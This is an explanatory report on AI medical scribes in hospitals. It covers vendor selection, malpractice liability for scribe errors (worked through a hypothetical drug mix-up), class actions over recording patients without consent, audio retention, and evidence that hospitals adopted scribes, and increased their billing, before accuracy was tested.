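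The local results Robinson reports are again about speed. A rheumatology service cut its backlog of patient letters from six months to 14 days, and an emergency care unit cut documentation time by 80%. With a single supplier, one bad update could affect the whole region at once, so the region has more reason than any single practice to test the notes regularly. Heidi is on Ontario's list too, but the Auditor General didn't name the products behind each error, so Midlands buyers can't use those results to judge Heidi.

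In November 2026, four months after the regional contract, Health Innovation West Midlands' page *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* still described AI scribes' effects on cost and safety as not well understood. The page is for a programme that helps NHS bodies buy and evaluate scribes.

### How American hospitals chose

US hospitals had no device review or government list to start from, so each health system set its own test, usually a short pilot with volunteers followed by a survey. At most of the systems in Olson and colleagues' study, the vendor sent out the survey. Vanderbilt went from a ten-clinician pilot to a full launch in ten months.

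Pilots like these mainly test whether doctors like the scribe, which is a sensible thing to check first because a scribe they dislike won't save anyone time. They are much less useful for judging accuracy, because a satisfied doctor may not have noticed the omissions. The Davis pilot came closest to a safety check, but its physicians rated fewer than one in 20 drafts.

Some health systems, such as UCLA and Duke, compared two products in randomised studies. These were far better tests than a satisfaction survey, but they mainly measured time and well-being.

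For many hospitals, the electronic record system had narrowed the choice before any pilot began. Epic's marketplace offered only 12 scribes in mid-2025, while US health systems were putting roughly 60 into practice. Linking a scribe to the record does improve safety, as NHS England also notes, because it avoids copying and pasting notes into the wrong chart. But checking for that link only tests how the software connects, and a linked scribe can leave out a patient's dizziness as easily as an unlinked one. Hospitals' financial reasons for buying quickly also mattered.

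A 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Veterans Affairs to hold two national AI competitions, one of them for tools that could document medical visits. The department's Veterans Health Administration (VHA) ran a blind comparison of 11 scribes from that competition with its own clinicians. No other buyer discussed here had comparable evidence about so many products.

The department has kept buying AI scribes, and Abridge won its place on the $775.7 million contract in 2026. The VHA's contracts did not let the researchers interpret each product's scores, so other hospitals could not use the results to choose between vendors.

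## Who answers for a wrong note or an unconsented recording?

When a clinician signs a note containing a scribe's error, US medical boards and malpractice insurers hold the clinician responsible. No malpractice case over a scribe's error has become public, so nobody knows how a court would divide the blame between the clinician, the hospital and the vendor. But patients have already sued over the recording itself, bringing at least four proposed class actions since November 2025 over hospitals' use of Abridge's scribe.

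### From a misheard drug to an injury

Suppose the doctor signs the draft from the invented visit without noticing that it lists hydralazine instead of the patient's hydroxyzine. Three weeks later, the patient asks for more of the tablets she takes at night for itching. A colleague who has never met her works from the note and prescribes hydralazine. She now takes two drugs that lower blood pressure, and the colleague doesn't know this is especially risky for her because the draft also left out her dizziness. Five weeks after the visit, she faints on the way to the bathroom and breaks her hip.

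The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong.

### The claim against the doctor

Malpractice law varies by state, but a patient typically has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is one the law compensates. In *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, Unutzer applies these four requirements to AI scribes.

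The duty is the easiest part to prove, because courts have held that physicians must keep competent records. Whether the doctor breached it depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. The patient's lawyer would point out that this doctor heard the word "hydroxyzine" herself and could have checked the line in seconds. The doctor's expert witness could reply that careful doctors often miss such errors, citing the experiment in which most physicians missed each error planted in replies to patients.

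That defence may grow stronger as scribes spread. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Physicians Practice (2026) that the first question is how widespread AI is, not how sophisticated. If most doctors skim their drafts, a jury might come to see skimming as normal care. In the same article, Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois cited a study suggesting that potential jurors may find it reasonable to follow an AI's recommendation even when it departs from standard care. But jurors might be less forgiving of a misheard drug name, since it isn't advice that the doctor weighed and accepted.

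The defence would be strongest on causation. Courts have accepted that a documentation failure caused an injury when it led directly to surgery on the wrong part of the body. Here, the colleague or the pharmacist could have asked why a blood-pressure drug was relieving an itch. Losartan can also cause fainting, and the patient was already dizzy before she took either drug. She could use an old bottle to prove that she used to take hydroxyzine, but it would be much harder to prove that she had mentioned the dizziness, because a hospital that deletes recordings after 30 days would have deleted hers before she fell.

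Unutzer concludes that the risk of liability in any one case is low, because the scribe must make a significant error, the doctor must miss it, the note must fall below the standard of care, and the patient must come to harm. But the risk adds up across many visits. If each clinician signs a note with a potentially serious error about once every seven weeks, as in the optimistic calculation from the Davis pilot, a health system with 1,000 clinicians would have about 7,000 such notes a year. If one in 1,000 of them led to an injury, a rate chosen only for illustration, about seven patients a year might have a claim.

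### The claim against the hospital

A hospital that employs a doctor is generally liable for her negligence, even if the hospital did nothing wrong itself. This rule, called vicarious liability, gives the patient a defendant with more money. But many US doctors work as independent contractors, and hospitals can often avoid vicarious liability for them.

The patient could also argue that the hospital was itself careless in choosing or supervising the tool. According to Medical Economics (2025), a hospital's duties include validation, training, consent procedures and auditing. The patient's lawyers would ask for the pilot results, the help-desk tickets and any complaints about wrong drug names. A hospital that had collected such complaints and not acted on them would be hard to defend.

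Hospitals might therefore be tempted not to collect such evidence. But a hospital that never checked its scribe's notes could be accused of negligence for not checking, and a satisfaction survey from a pilot would be a weak defense.

### The claim against the vendor

A patient suing the vendor would probably rely on product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. She would first have to persuade the court that an AI scribe is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, though some recent decisions have treated it as a product.

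She could then argue that the design was defective, which in many states requires showing that a safer design was feasible. That may not be difficult here, because her earlier notes presumably listed hydroxyzine and not hydralazine, so a scribe connected to her record could have flagged hydralazine as new.

She could instead argue that the vendor's warnings were inadequate. The vendor would reply that it had told clinicians to review every draft. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes how hard it is for developers to disclose known failures without making the product less useful or overstating the risk. A general warning that notes may contain errors doesn't alert the doctor to mix-ups between drugs with similar names, but doctors might not read a warning long enough to cover every known weakness.

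The vendor would also argue that the doctor's review broke the chain of causation between the scribe's error and the injury. This argument is weaker if the vendor could have foreseen that busy doctors would miss errors, and research on automation bias makes that easy to foresee.

The patient would have trouble showing what went wrong inside the software. A scribe produces a different note each time it processes the same visit, according to Healthcare Dive, so an expert who reran the recording might get "hydroxyzine". *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, a 2026 paper, notes that no established standards exist for audit trails of how a note was generated. The vendor may also have updated the software since the visit without telling the hospital.

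Most scribe vendors lack a legal defence that makers of some medical devices can try. Medical Economics describes *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether a manufacturer could use an FDA authorisation to block patients' injury claims. A vendor whose scribe falls outside device law avoids FDA scrutiny before sale but has no authorisation to invoke, so it may be easier to sue.

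### Why the signature matters so much

Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign entries in the record, and Unutzer points out that the signature identifies the responsible physician whether or not AI helped write the note. If a note lists the wrong drug, the patient's lawyer can therefore name the person who confirmed it. To blame the vendor, the lawyer would need software experts and internal company documents, and would have to rely on legal theories that few courts have considered.

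Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that the person closest to an AI system can end up with most of the legal responsibility for it, even if she barely controls it. The warning has some force for scribes, because the doctor didn't choose the speech recogniser, can't change it, and often didn't choose the product either.

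Still, the doctor was the only professional who heard the patient say "hydroxyzine", so the law can reasonably expect her to catch that error. It is much less reasonable to expect her to notice an omission that nothing on the screen points to. But the vendor could correct the same mistake for all its customers at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, a policy paper, argues that the current rules don't do enough to encourage either safe use or innovation. If doctors and their insurers pay for most errors, vendors have less financial reason to prevent them.

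### What contracts can change

Three kinds of contract clause can decide who ends up paying. In a disclaimer, the vendor states that it doesn't guarantee accurate notes and that the clinician must check them. In an indemnity, one side promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A cap limits the total one side can owe the other.

*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* tells organisations to consider the indemnity clauses in their vendor contracts but offers no specific advice, because these contracts are confidential and differ by vendor and customer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often vendors agree to pay for injuries caused by their errors.

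Small practices often accept standard terms without negotiating. Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, describes clicking "I agree" on an update to a tool she used in practice, as she says most doctors do. She no longer ignores such agreements.

Suppose a practice with ten doctors pays $300 per doctor per month for its scribe, or $36,000 a year. The contract requires the vendor to indemnify the practice, but caps the total at one year's fees, a common limit in commercial software contracts. If the practice's insurer settles the hip-fracture claim for $900,000, the vendor owes at most $36,000, or 4% of the settlement, and the practice or its insurer pays the rest.

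The cap limits only what the practice can recover, not what the patient can claim from the vendor directly, because she never signed the contract. A large hospital system can negotiate better terms. Medical Economics notes that such contracts can shift liability long before a case reaches court.

### What insurers and medical boards advise

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, holds physicians fully responsible for their documentation, however they produce it. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, cites this guidance in *Using AI medical scribes*. The insurer also asks how safe it is to sign AI-written text automatically, and how a chart should separate the physician's own observations from the software's.

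Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, another malpractice insurer, said in the 2025 Medical Economics article that physicians "bear the biggest risk". Her company now publishes the *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, which divides the precautions between organisations and individual clinicians. The company presents them as guidelines, not rules.

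The experts in Healthcare Dive's September 2026 article also recommend that hospitals choose products centrally, set deadlines so that doctors review notes while they remember the visit, retrain staff when the software changes, and keep auditing notes after the pilot ends. These measures are sensible, but almost all of them require more of clinicians and hospitals, and none gives the vendor a reason to improve its product. A strict written policy can also hurt a doctor in court. If the hospital requires her to check every dose and the software's logs show that she signed after four seconds, the patient's lawyer can use the policy and the logs against her.

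Insurers have a financial reason to care about notes. CRICO's *Documentation Benchmark* reports that documentation failures appeared in one in five malpractice cases in Candello, a national claims database. The odds of a payment were 140% higher in these cases, and the payments were about 54% larger. If insurers paid in 30% of other cases, for example, odds 140% higher would mean they paid in about 51% of cases with documentation failures.

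These figures aren't about scribes, and some of the association could exist because documentation fails most often when care is also poor. Scribes could make claims easier or harder to defend. A scribe might record a discussion of risks that a tired surgeon would have left out of the note, but some of the UCSF physicians' complaints were that scribes documented such discussions poorly.

### No court has tested this

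Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer at Huron Consulting Group, warned in the article that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such lawsuits move slowly through the courts. Some parties may also settle privately. Hogan Lovells finds little case law on how to divide liability for injuries from medical AI, and notes that the number of companies and people involved makes causation hard to establish.

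The absence of cases is weak evidence that the notes are safe. Scribes reached most hospitals only in 2025, and patients in many states have two or three years to sue. A patient may never find out that a scribe wrote the sentence that harmed her. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025) suggests that cancer care is especially exposed. It has separate terminology for more than 400 types of cancer, which makes errors more likely, and its treatment decisions can change the course of a patient's life.

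### When is it legal to record a visit?

A lawsuit over recording doesn't depend on whether the note was accurate. Federal wiretap law and most states generally require only one participant's consent to record a conversation, so a doctor in those states can often record a visit legally without asking. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent.

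Some states have special recording rules for health care. Vermont law prohibits both patients and providers from recording telehealth visits, a legislative lawyer told a committee in a January 2026 hearing transcribed by Golden Dome VT (2026). The committee was considering a bill to allow recording if both sides agree.

HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, lets a hospital share patients' information with a contractor such as a scribe vendor under a suitable agreement. But the law firm Alston & Bird warns that following HIPAA is not a complete defence, because stricter state privacy laws still apply. The firm compares the scribe lawsuits to earlier ones over tracking software on hospital websites.

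Newer AI laws mostly deal with other problems. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on certain AI-written messages to patients, and its AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from posing as licensed clinicians. Paubox's *Sutter and MemorialCare face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* notes that these laws focus on disclosure and deception, so patients are relying on older privacy statutes to challenge recordings. A Texas law, in force since the same month, comes closer by requiring providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, but it does not require them to ask for consent.

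### Four lawsuits over one vendor's scribe

| Hospital or health system | When and where | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | Filed late November 2025, San Diego Superior Court | Recorded visits without consent and falsely noted in charts that patients had agreed |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Filed 8 April 2026, federal court in Northern California | Recorded visits and sent the audio to outside servers without informed consent |
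| Allegheny Health Network | Reported 5 November 2026, Pittsburgh | Use of the scribe broke Pennsylvania's wiretapping law |
| Dayton Children's Hospital | Reported 29 November 2026, federal court | Let the vendor use children's recordings to improve its products |

All four cases concern Abridge's scribe. This probably has more to do with how many hospitals use it, and perhaps with lawyers copying a complaint that looked successful, than with anything unusual about how it handles recordings.

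Sharp began using the scribe in April 2025, according to the complaint summarised in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* that the plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, had an appointment that July and learned of the recording when he read his notes. He is seeking damages and corrections to his medical record. Sharp told a reporter that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. No ruling in the case appears to be public.

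The most damaging allegation, described in Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*, is that charts stated that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when they had not. If a template added that text automatically, Sharp would have trouble using it to prove consent even for patients who did agree.

The Sutter complaint, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), shows why hospitals take these cases seriously. The three plaintiffs rely on several laws that set damages in advance:

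- California's Invasion of Privacy Act allows $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more.
- California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act allows $1,000 for a negligent release of a patient's information, with no need to show harm.
- The federal Wiretap Act allows up to $10,000.

A hospital that illegally recorded one visit by each of 10,000 patients could owe $50 million under the first of these laws alone. By contrast, the patient who broke her hip has to prove both a breach and an injury, and her lawyer has to pay expert witnesses to support a single claim.

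The case has weak points. Federal law generally requires only one participant's consent, and the doctor chose to record, so the federal claim has to overcome that rule. The plaintiffs also say only that the handling of recordings "may involve" access for purposes such as improving the vendor's models, so they don't yet seem to have proof. Abridge is not named, though the complaint allows for up to 100 more defendants.

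*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on the Pittsburgh case. An earlier Pennsylvania ruling shows one way such claims can fail. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed a wiretapping suit over software on Penn Highlands Healthcare's website because the plaintiffs hadn't described their own use of the site in enough detail (Inside Class Actions, *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools*, 2026). Patients who object to a scribe should find it easier to give enough detail, because they can name the date, the doctor and what they talked about.

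The Dayton case raises a different issue, because Ohio requires only one participant's consent to record. Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that a parent of two patients says nobody told her family about the scribe, and that the lawsuit accuses the hospital of not getting proper consent for the vendor to use recordings. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Van Alstin also writes that the case has class-action status, but it is probably still a proposed class, because courts rarely grant that status so early.

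Whether the vendor trains on recordings matters in all four cases. A vendor that only drafts the note works for the hospital, much as an outside typist once did. If it also uses the recordings to improve a product it sells to others, the hospital will find it harder to argue that patients accepted this when they agreed to let the vendor help with their notes.

### What would good consent look like?

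Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (no relation to the record vendor Epic), argues that hospitals should ask for recording consent separately from other paperwork, ask more than once, and let patients withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she said in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026).

Scribes save only about a minute per half-hour visit. If explaining the recording and asking for consent takes 20 seconds at every visit, it uses up a third of the time saved. This gives busy clinics a reason to rely on a sign in the waiting room or a line in the intake form, which are the practices most likely to lead to lawsuits.

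Recording calls for the most caution in mental health care, because patients may describe things they have told nobody else. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly record sessions with AI tools, which worries patients and some practitioners.

### Should hospitals keep the audio?

A single visit can produce an audio file, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* points out that each has its own consequences for access, storage and disclosure. Hospitals have to decide how long to keep each one, including whether to delete audio and transcripts after 30 days, as one health network does.

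The main argument for deleting recordings early is that nobody can steal or leak a recording that no longer exists. If 1,000 clinicians each record 28 visits a week, a hospital that deletes after 30 days holds about 120,000 recordings at any time. A hospital that deletes after three years would hold about 4.4 million, so a single breach could expose 36 times as many.

Early deletion also limits what lawyers can demand. With a complete transcript, a lawyer could present every relevant sentence that the note left out as evidence of carelessness, even when the omission had nothing to do with the injury. Hospitals that kept the files would also have to pay people to search and review them. And patients may speak more freely if they know the recording will soon be deleted.

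Deletion rules don't recall copies that have already been sent. In the Ontario hospital breach of September 2024, the unapproved transcription tool automatically sent its notes to former staff, so a 30-day deletion rule would not have helped. The hospital needed to keep unapproved tools out of its meetings and remove former staff from its mailing lists.

Keeping recordings longer can help settle what people said. In the example, the audio could prove that the patient said "hydroxyzine" and mentioned her dizziness. It could also clear the doctor if the patient had said "hydralazine" by mistake. A 30-day limit covers only about 4% of a two-year period for bringing a claim, and patients often discover an error much later. Researchers also need recordings to find out whether clinicians check drafts less carefully over time.

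A hospital that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant evidence. But this duty helps only if someone complains while the recording still exists, and a patient who doesn't know about the recording can't ask the hospital to save it.

Even a patient who asks in time may not get a copy. In 2026, a Washington judge ruled against a patient named Raphael who wanted a recording from The Vancouver Clinic. According to AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge considered the audio to be for administrative purposes, like a doctor's handwritten notes, and the ruling was one of the first in the country. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. The judge's reasoning is also more convincing for audio that nobody plays back than for a transcript that the doctor consults while editing the note. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled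 To The Recording?*, on a patient's attempt to get a telehealth recording, suggests that more such disputes may follow. The ruling concerned a patient's right to request the audio, so a patient who sues for malpractice might still obtain it as evidence.

Lewis (2026) argues in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* that health care needs rules on privacy and control of recordings before scribes become compulsory. Hospitals could delete most audio quickly but, with patients' permission, keep a small random sample for accuracy checks. They could also save the recording whenever a patient reports a problem, and offer each patient a copy so that the person with the most at stake can decide whether to keep it.

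One possible compromise is to delete the audio and keep the transcript, which takes up little space, doesn't contain the patient's voice, and would preserve the evidence of the dizziness. But if speech recognition misheard the drug, the transcript would also contain "hydralazine" and support the wrong account of what the patient said.

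## Why did purchase run ahead of proof?

By June 2025, most US hospitals that run on Epic belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one. The two main randomised trials came out five to six months later, and the first large audit of several products' notes fourteen months later. Purchase therefore ran ahead of published proof of both benefits and accuracy.

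Hospitals bought AI scribes before the evidence was in because clinicians felt relief from note-writing within weeks, the tool could be added to an existing record system, and a wrong note usually causes harm later, when it is hard to trace. Money has since become a stronger motive. Studies published in 2026 found that scribes increase hospital billing, with estimates from about $2,000 to nearly $14,000 per clinician a year, though insurers dispute whether the higher bills reflect more care.

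### Uptake and evidence, date by date

Yang and Graetz's *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* counts Epic hospitals as of June 2025, so these hospitals may have passed the halfway mark months earlier. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the insurers' side, cites an autumn 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit health systems in which 60% were testing scribes or had fully deployed them. This seems to be the survey that Yang and Graetz describe as finding use at every system. If so, that 100% probably included systems that had not yet started testing.

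Independent accuracy tests began to appear in 2025, but they were small. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits on a laptop to five scribes running on a phone, then graded the notes against a list of key facts for each case. The paper came out on 9 October 2025, as the AHA's second hospital survey was closing.

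| Date | Uptake | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Permanente Medical Group starts a pilot with more than 3,400 physicians | Mostly small pilots |
| Autumn 2024 | 60% of 43 nonprofit systems are testing or have deployed scribes | A vendor's study of its own error rates, as a preprint |
| June 2025 | 62.6% of Epic hospitals are in a system that has bought one | The vendor's study, in a journal (May) |
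| October 2025 | 73% of hospitals report ambient documentation | Anderson and colleagues' test of five products |
| November–December 2025 | About three in ten physicians use AI to help write notes (that winter) | The UCLA and UW Health randomised trials |
| April 2026 | Epic's own scribe has been on sale for two months | The VHA's comparison of 11 products with clinicians, and the five-system study in *JAMA* |
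| August 2026 | More than 150 health systems use Abridge (July) | Fox and colleagues' audit of 565 drafts |

Publication delay explains part of the gap for the trials. Both had finished by March 2025, so hospitals could have read the results before the June count if journals had published them faster. The trials found less exhaustion and modest time savings, roughly what buyers expected, so earlier publication probably would not have changed many decisions.

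No large independent study of accuracy was awaiting publication. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found 52 empirical studies published between 2023 and 2026, most of them small pilots or observational studies. Only four (8%) were randomised trials. Formal accuracy audits were rare, and studies in real clinics almost never tracked errors systematically or graded the harm they could do. They also seldom reported room noise or microphone position, though both affect the transcript. When researchers did audit notes, they found substantial error rates and recurring omissions.

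The review proposes a two-tier checklist called REDI-ADS. The first tier is bench tests and an explicit classification of errors before a hospital starts using a scribe, and the second is evidence of safe workflow, patient consent and long-term monitoring. The VHA's comparison is the closest any buyer has come to meeting the first tier, and it came out after most hospitals had bought scribes.

A second review, in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, graded scribes on a technology readiness scale, which runs from a basic idea to a product proven in everyday use. Its conclusion is its title, *Digital scribe validation remains at an early stage* (2026). Vendors also change scribes while hospitals are using them, as *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) points out, so even a prompt trial may test a version that customers no longer have.

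### The case for buying early

Hospitals had some evidence when they bought AI scribes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reviewed studies in real clinics published up to 2024, and most large systems ran their own pilots. Kaiser Permanente ran two before its wide rollout. Use also grew more slowly than purchases. At Vanderbilt, where every eligible clinician had access, the scribe contributed to about one visit note in five after ten weeks.

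A draft note is also less dangerous than an automated diagnosis, because the clinician has heard the conversation and already decided on the treatment. A doctor who dislikes the tool can stop using it the same day. Hospitals never asked for randomised trials of templates or dictation software, which also put errors into notes. A hospital that waited for the trials would have left its doctors without the relief for two more years, and the trials showed that the relief was probably real.

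This is a good reason to buy a scribe, but it doesn't justify leaving the notes unchecked. Even a limited share of visits can produce many errors. The Permanente Medical Group's physicians used a scribe in about 2.58 million visits before the end of 2024. If their drafts had contained potentially serious errors as often as those at Davis (5.3%), clinicians would have had to catch about 137,000 of them before any randomised trial reported results. The two groups used different products, so this is only a rough indication of scale.

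Cost can't explain the missing audits either. A hospital buying licenses for 1,000 clinicians at $200 a month each would spend $2.4 million a year. Paying reviewers $150 an hour to check 400 drafts against the recordings, at 20 minutes each, would cost about $20,000, less than 1% of the subscription. If 5.3% of drafts had a serious error, a sample of that size would measure the rate to within about two percentage points.

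### Quick relief and slow harm

A hospital can learn from a pilot within a month whether clinicians like an AI scribe. Clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study reported much less burnout after 30 days. Hospital executives hear from these clinicians, who want to keep the tool.

Hospitals hear about a scribe's benefits from hundreds of grateful doctors, but they may never learn about its errors. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an error from Fox and colleagues' audit. In a test consultation, a clinician examined a sore wrist and suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the spica as applied. In a real clinic, another doctor might read that note months later and conclude that the splint had failed. By then many hospitals would have deleted the recording, so the mistake would look like the first doctor's.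 If the hospital learned of the error at all, it would be from a puzzled patient.

Hospitals also compete for doctors. In the example above, the hospital pays $2.4 million a year. If replacing a physician cost $500,000 in recruitment and lost income, an illustrative figure, the scribe would pay for itself by keeping five physicians who would otherwise have left. Nobody has shown that scribes improve retention, since the trials lasted no more than six months. But a hospital has an obvious recruiting problem if its neighbour offers a scribe and it can't, and health systems advertised theirs. Wennberg and colleagues list announcements by UPMC, Emory Healthcare, Northwestern Medicine and Tampa General Hospital, among others. Abridge described its agreement with the University of Kansas Health System, covering more than 140 locations, as the first major rollout of generative AI in health care.

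Epic's record system made AI scribes easy to buy, because a hospital choosing from its marketplace could expect the product to work inside the software its doctors already used. This also helps explain why three products dominated the installations, even though about 60 were on sale.

Prices probably fell too, but there is little public evidence. Skila AI, a technology news site, puts subscriptions at $99 to $299 per provider a month. Contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't compare these prices with what hospitals paid in 2023. The number of vendors and Epic's entry in 2026 should push prices down.

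### Which hospitals bought first

Busier and financially stronger nonprofit hospitals bought first. Yang and Graetz linked their list of Epic hospitals to AHA survey data from 2012 to 2023 and estimated each group's probability of adoption with the other characteristics held constant:

| Characteristic | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Workload per staff member | 61.7% in the least busy quarter | 73.1% in the busiest quarter |
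| Operating margin | 58.0% in the weakest quarter | 67.6% in the strongest quarter |
| Location | 54.3% outside metropolitan areas | 64.7% in metropolitan areas |
| Region | 54.9% in the Midwest | 69.5% in the South |
| Ownership | 28.8% for-profit, 45.0% government | 70.2% nonprofit |

Hospitals with at least 400 beds made up 12.9% of adopters and 7.9% of non-adopters. Teaching status made no clear difference. Hospitals that qualify for extra federal payments because they treat many low-income patients were slightly more likely to adopt (64.3% against 57.8%), so hospital wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern.

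The workload result fits the idea that hospitals bought scribes to relieve overworked staff, because Yang and Graetz measured workload before the hospitals adopted them. But the comparisons count every hospital in a system as an adopter when the system buys scribes, which could exaggerate the effect of nonprofit ownership and obscure the effect of size.

The low rate among for-profit hospitals is the most surprising result. If hospitals had bought scribes mainly to bill more, for-profit hospitals should have been among the first. Yang and Graetz suggest that owners differ in how willing they are to pay for an uncertain return. The return was uncertain in 2025. EMARKETER's *AI medical scribes provide relief to doctors* summarised a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that found less burnout, but it was too early to know whether scribes would reduce costs. The data also leave out for-profit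 hospitals that don't use Epic. Wennberg and colleagues' list includes HCA Healthcare, a very large for-profit chain that mostly uses other record systems and started with a scribe from Augmedix.

Hospitals and clinics that can't afford AI scribes may fall behind. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in 2026 that under-resourced hospitals, health centres and small practices may be unable to pay for these tools or the technical support and training they need.

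### What a scribe costs and what it brings in

The largest published estimate of extra billing comes from a draft paper by Aslim and colleagues, circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They report that access to Abridge raised physicians' monthly output by about 20%, measured in work relative value units (wRVUs). Physicians had five to six more appointments a month and about three more visits at the two highest billing levels, Levels 4 and 5.

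The design has strengths. Physicians didn't know in advance when they would get access, and the groups showed no sign of diverging beforehand. The estimate covers everyone with access, whether or not they used the scribe, so it doesn't depend on which physicians chose to use it. Abridge supplied data on use and gave administrative support, and the paper opens with a quotation from its chief executive. The billing figures, reassuringly, come from the network's own records, but according to the paper, a full analysis of those records is still to come.

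The numbers also need checking. The paper puts the gain at about 35 wRVUs a month on an average of 226.8 and calls this 21%. It is

$$\frac{35}{226.8} \approx 15\%$$

A gain of 21% would be about 48 wRVUs, and the extra visits don't seem to explain even 35. Six extra complex visits at 2.80 wRVUs each would add 17, and moving three others up from simple visits, at 1.30 each, would add 4.5. That leaves about 14 of the 35 unexplained. New patients, procedures and tests that follow from the extra visits could account for some of that. The network may also have made another change when it gave physicians access, such as in how it trained them to document visits for billing.

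Two other studies found much smaller gains. The University of California, San Francisco, followed 1,565 physicians and 1.2 million outpatient visits. According to Digital Health Insights, those with a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than those without. At Medicare's 2025 rate of $32.35 per unit, that makes

$$1.81 \times 52 \times \$32.35 \approx \$3{,}045 \text{ a year}$$

which matches the published figure of $3,044. Physicians with a scribe also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%, and insurers rejected no more of their claims, according to UCSF. The physicians were early volunteers at a single system. Lead author A Jay Holmgren said the study can't tell whether the gains came from more services or from different coding. Holmgren also worked on Rotenstein and colleagues' five-system study, which found $167 a month.

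| Source | Setting | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Five academic systems, adopters against non-adopters | About $2,000 |
| UCSF | One system, volunteers against other physicians | $3,044 |
| Medical Economics | One multihospital system after its rollout | About $12,000 |
| A scribe vendor, cited by Wennberg and colleagues | Marketing claim | $13,000 |
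| Aslim and colleagues | One network, staggered access | About $13,600, using the Medicare rate above |

The figure of about $12,000 comes from a system where Medical Economics (2026) reported that monthly revenue per provider rose by $1,004 after the rollout. Level 5 visits by established patients rose by 5% and Level 4 visits by 7%. Such a comparison would also include the effects of anything else that raised billing over the same period. All the Medicare-based figures could understate income from privately insured patients, because private insurers usually pay more.

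At a subscription of $1,200 to $3,600 a year, a scribe roughly pays for itself under the two lower estimates, before counting the staff who install and support it. Under the three higher ones, it returns roughly three to eleven times its price. Riverside, a health system that uses Abridge, said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the added revenue more than covers the cost, without more visits. Aslim and colleagues value the gains nationally at between $1.6 million and $1 billion, a range too wide to guide a decision.

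### More care, better notes or inflated bills?

Coding intensity is how complex, and therefore how expensive, the billed visits are for a given group of patients. It can rise even if doctors do nothing wrong.

Suppose a patient comes in about her blood pressure, and the doctor adjusts her tablets and also reviews her diabetes, which is stable. If the doctor is in a hurry and writes only about blood pressure, the note supports a Level 3 visit. A scribe would include the diabetes, and managing two chronic illnesses generally supports Level 4. The higher bill is correct, and the clinic had been charging too little. But if the patient only said "my sugar's been fine" on the way out, and the scribe recorded diabetes as a condition the doctor had reviewed and managed, the higher bill would overstate the care.

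Aslim and colleagues argue that the shift reflects care physicians delivered rather than an increase in coding intensity. They suggest that scribes record work physicians used to leave out of the bill, or that physicians with more time take on harder cases. Taking on harder cases would mean more care, but billing for work that used to be left out is a rise in coding intensity, even if every code is right. The study also can't rule out inflated notes, because it didn't compare the notes or the bills with the recordings.

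Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* (dated March 2026 by HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*) used insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. For new patients, the share rose by 13 to 20 points and reached 80% at one system.

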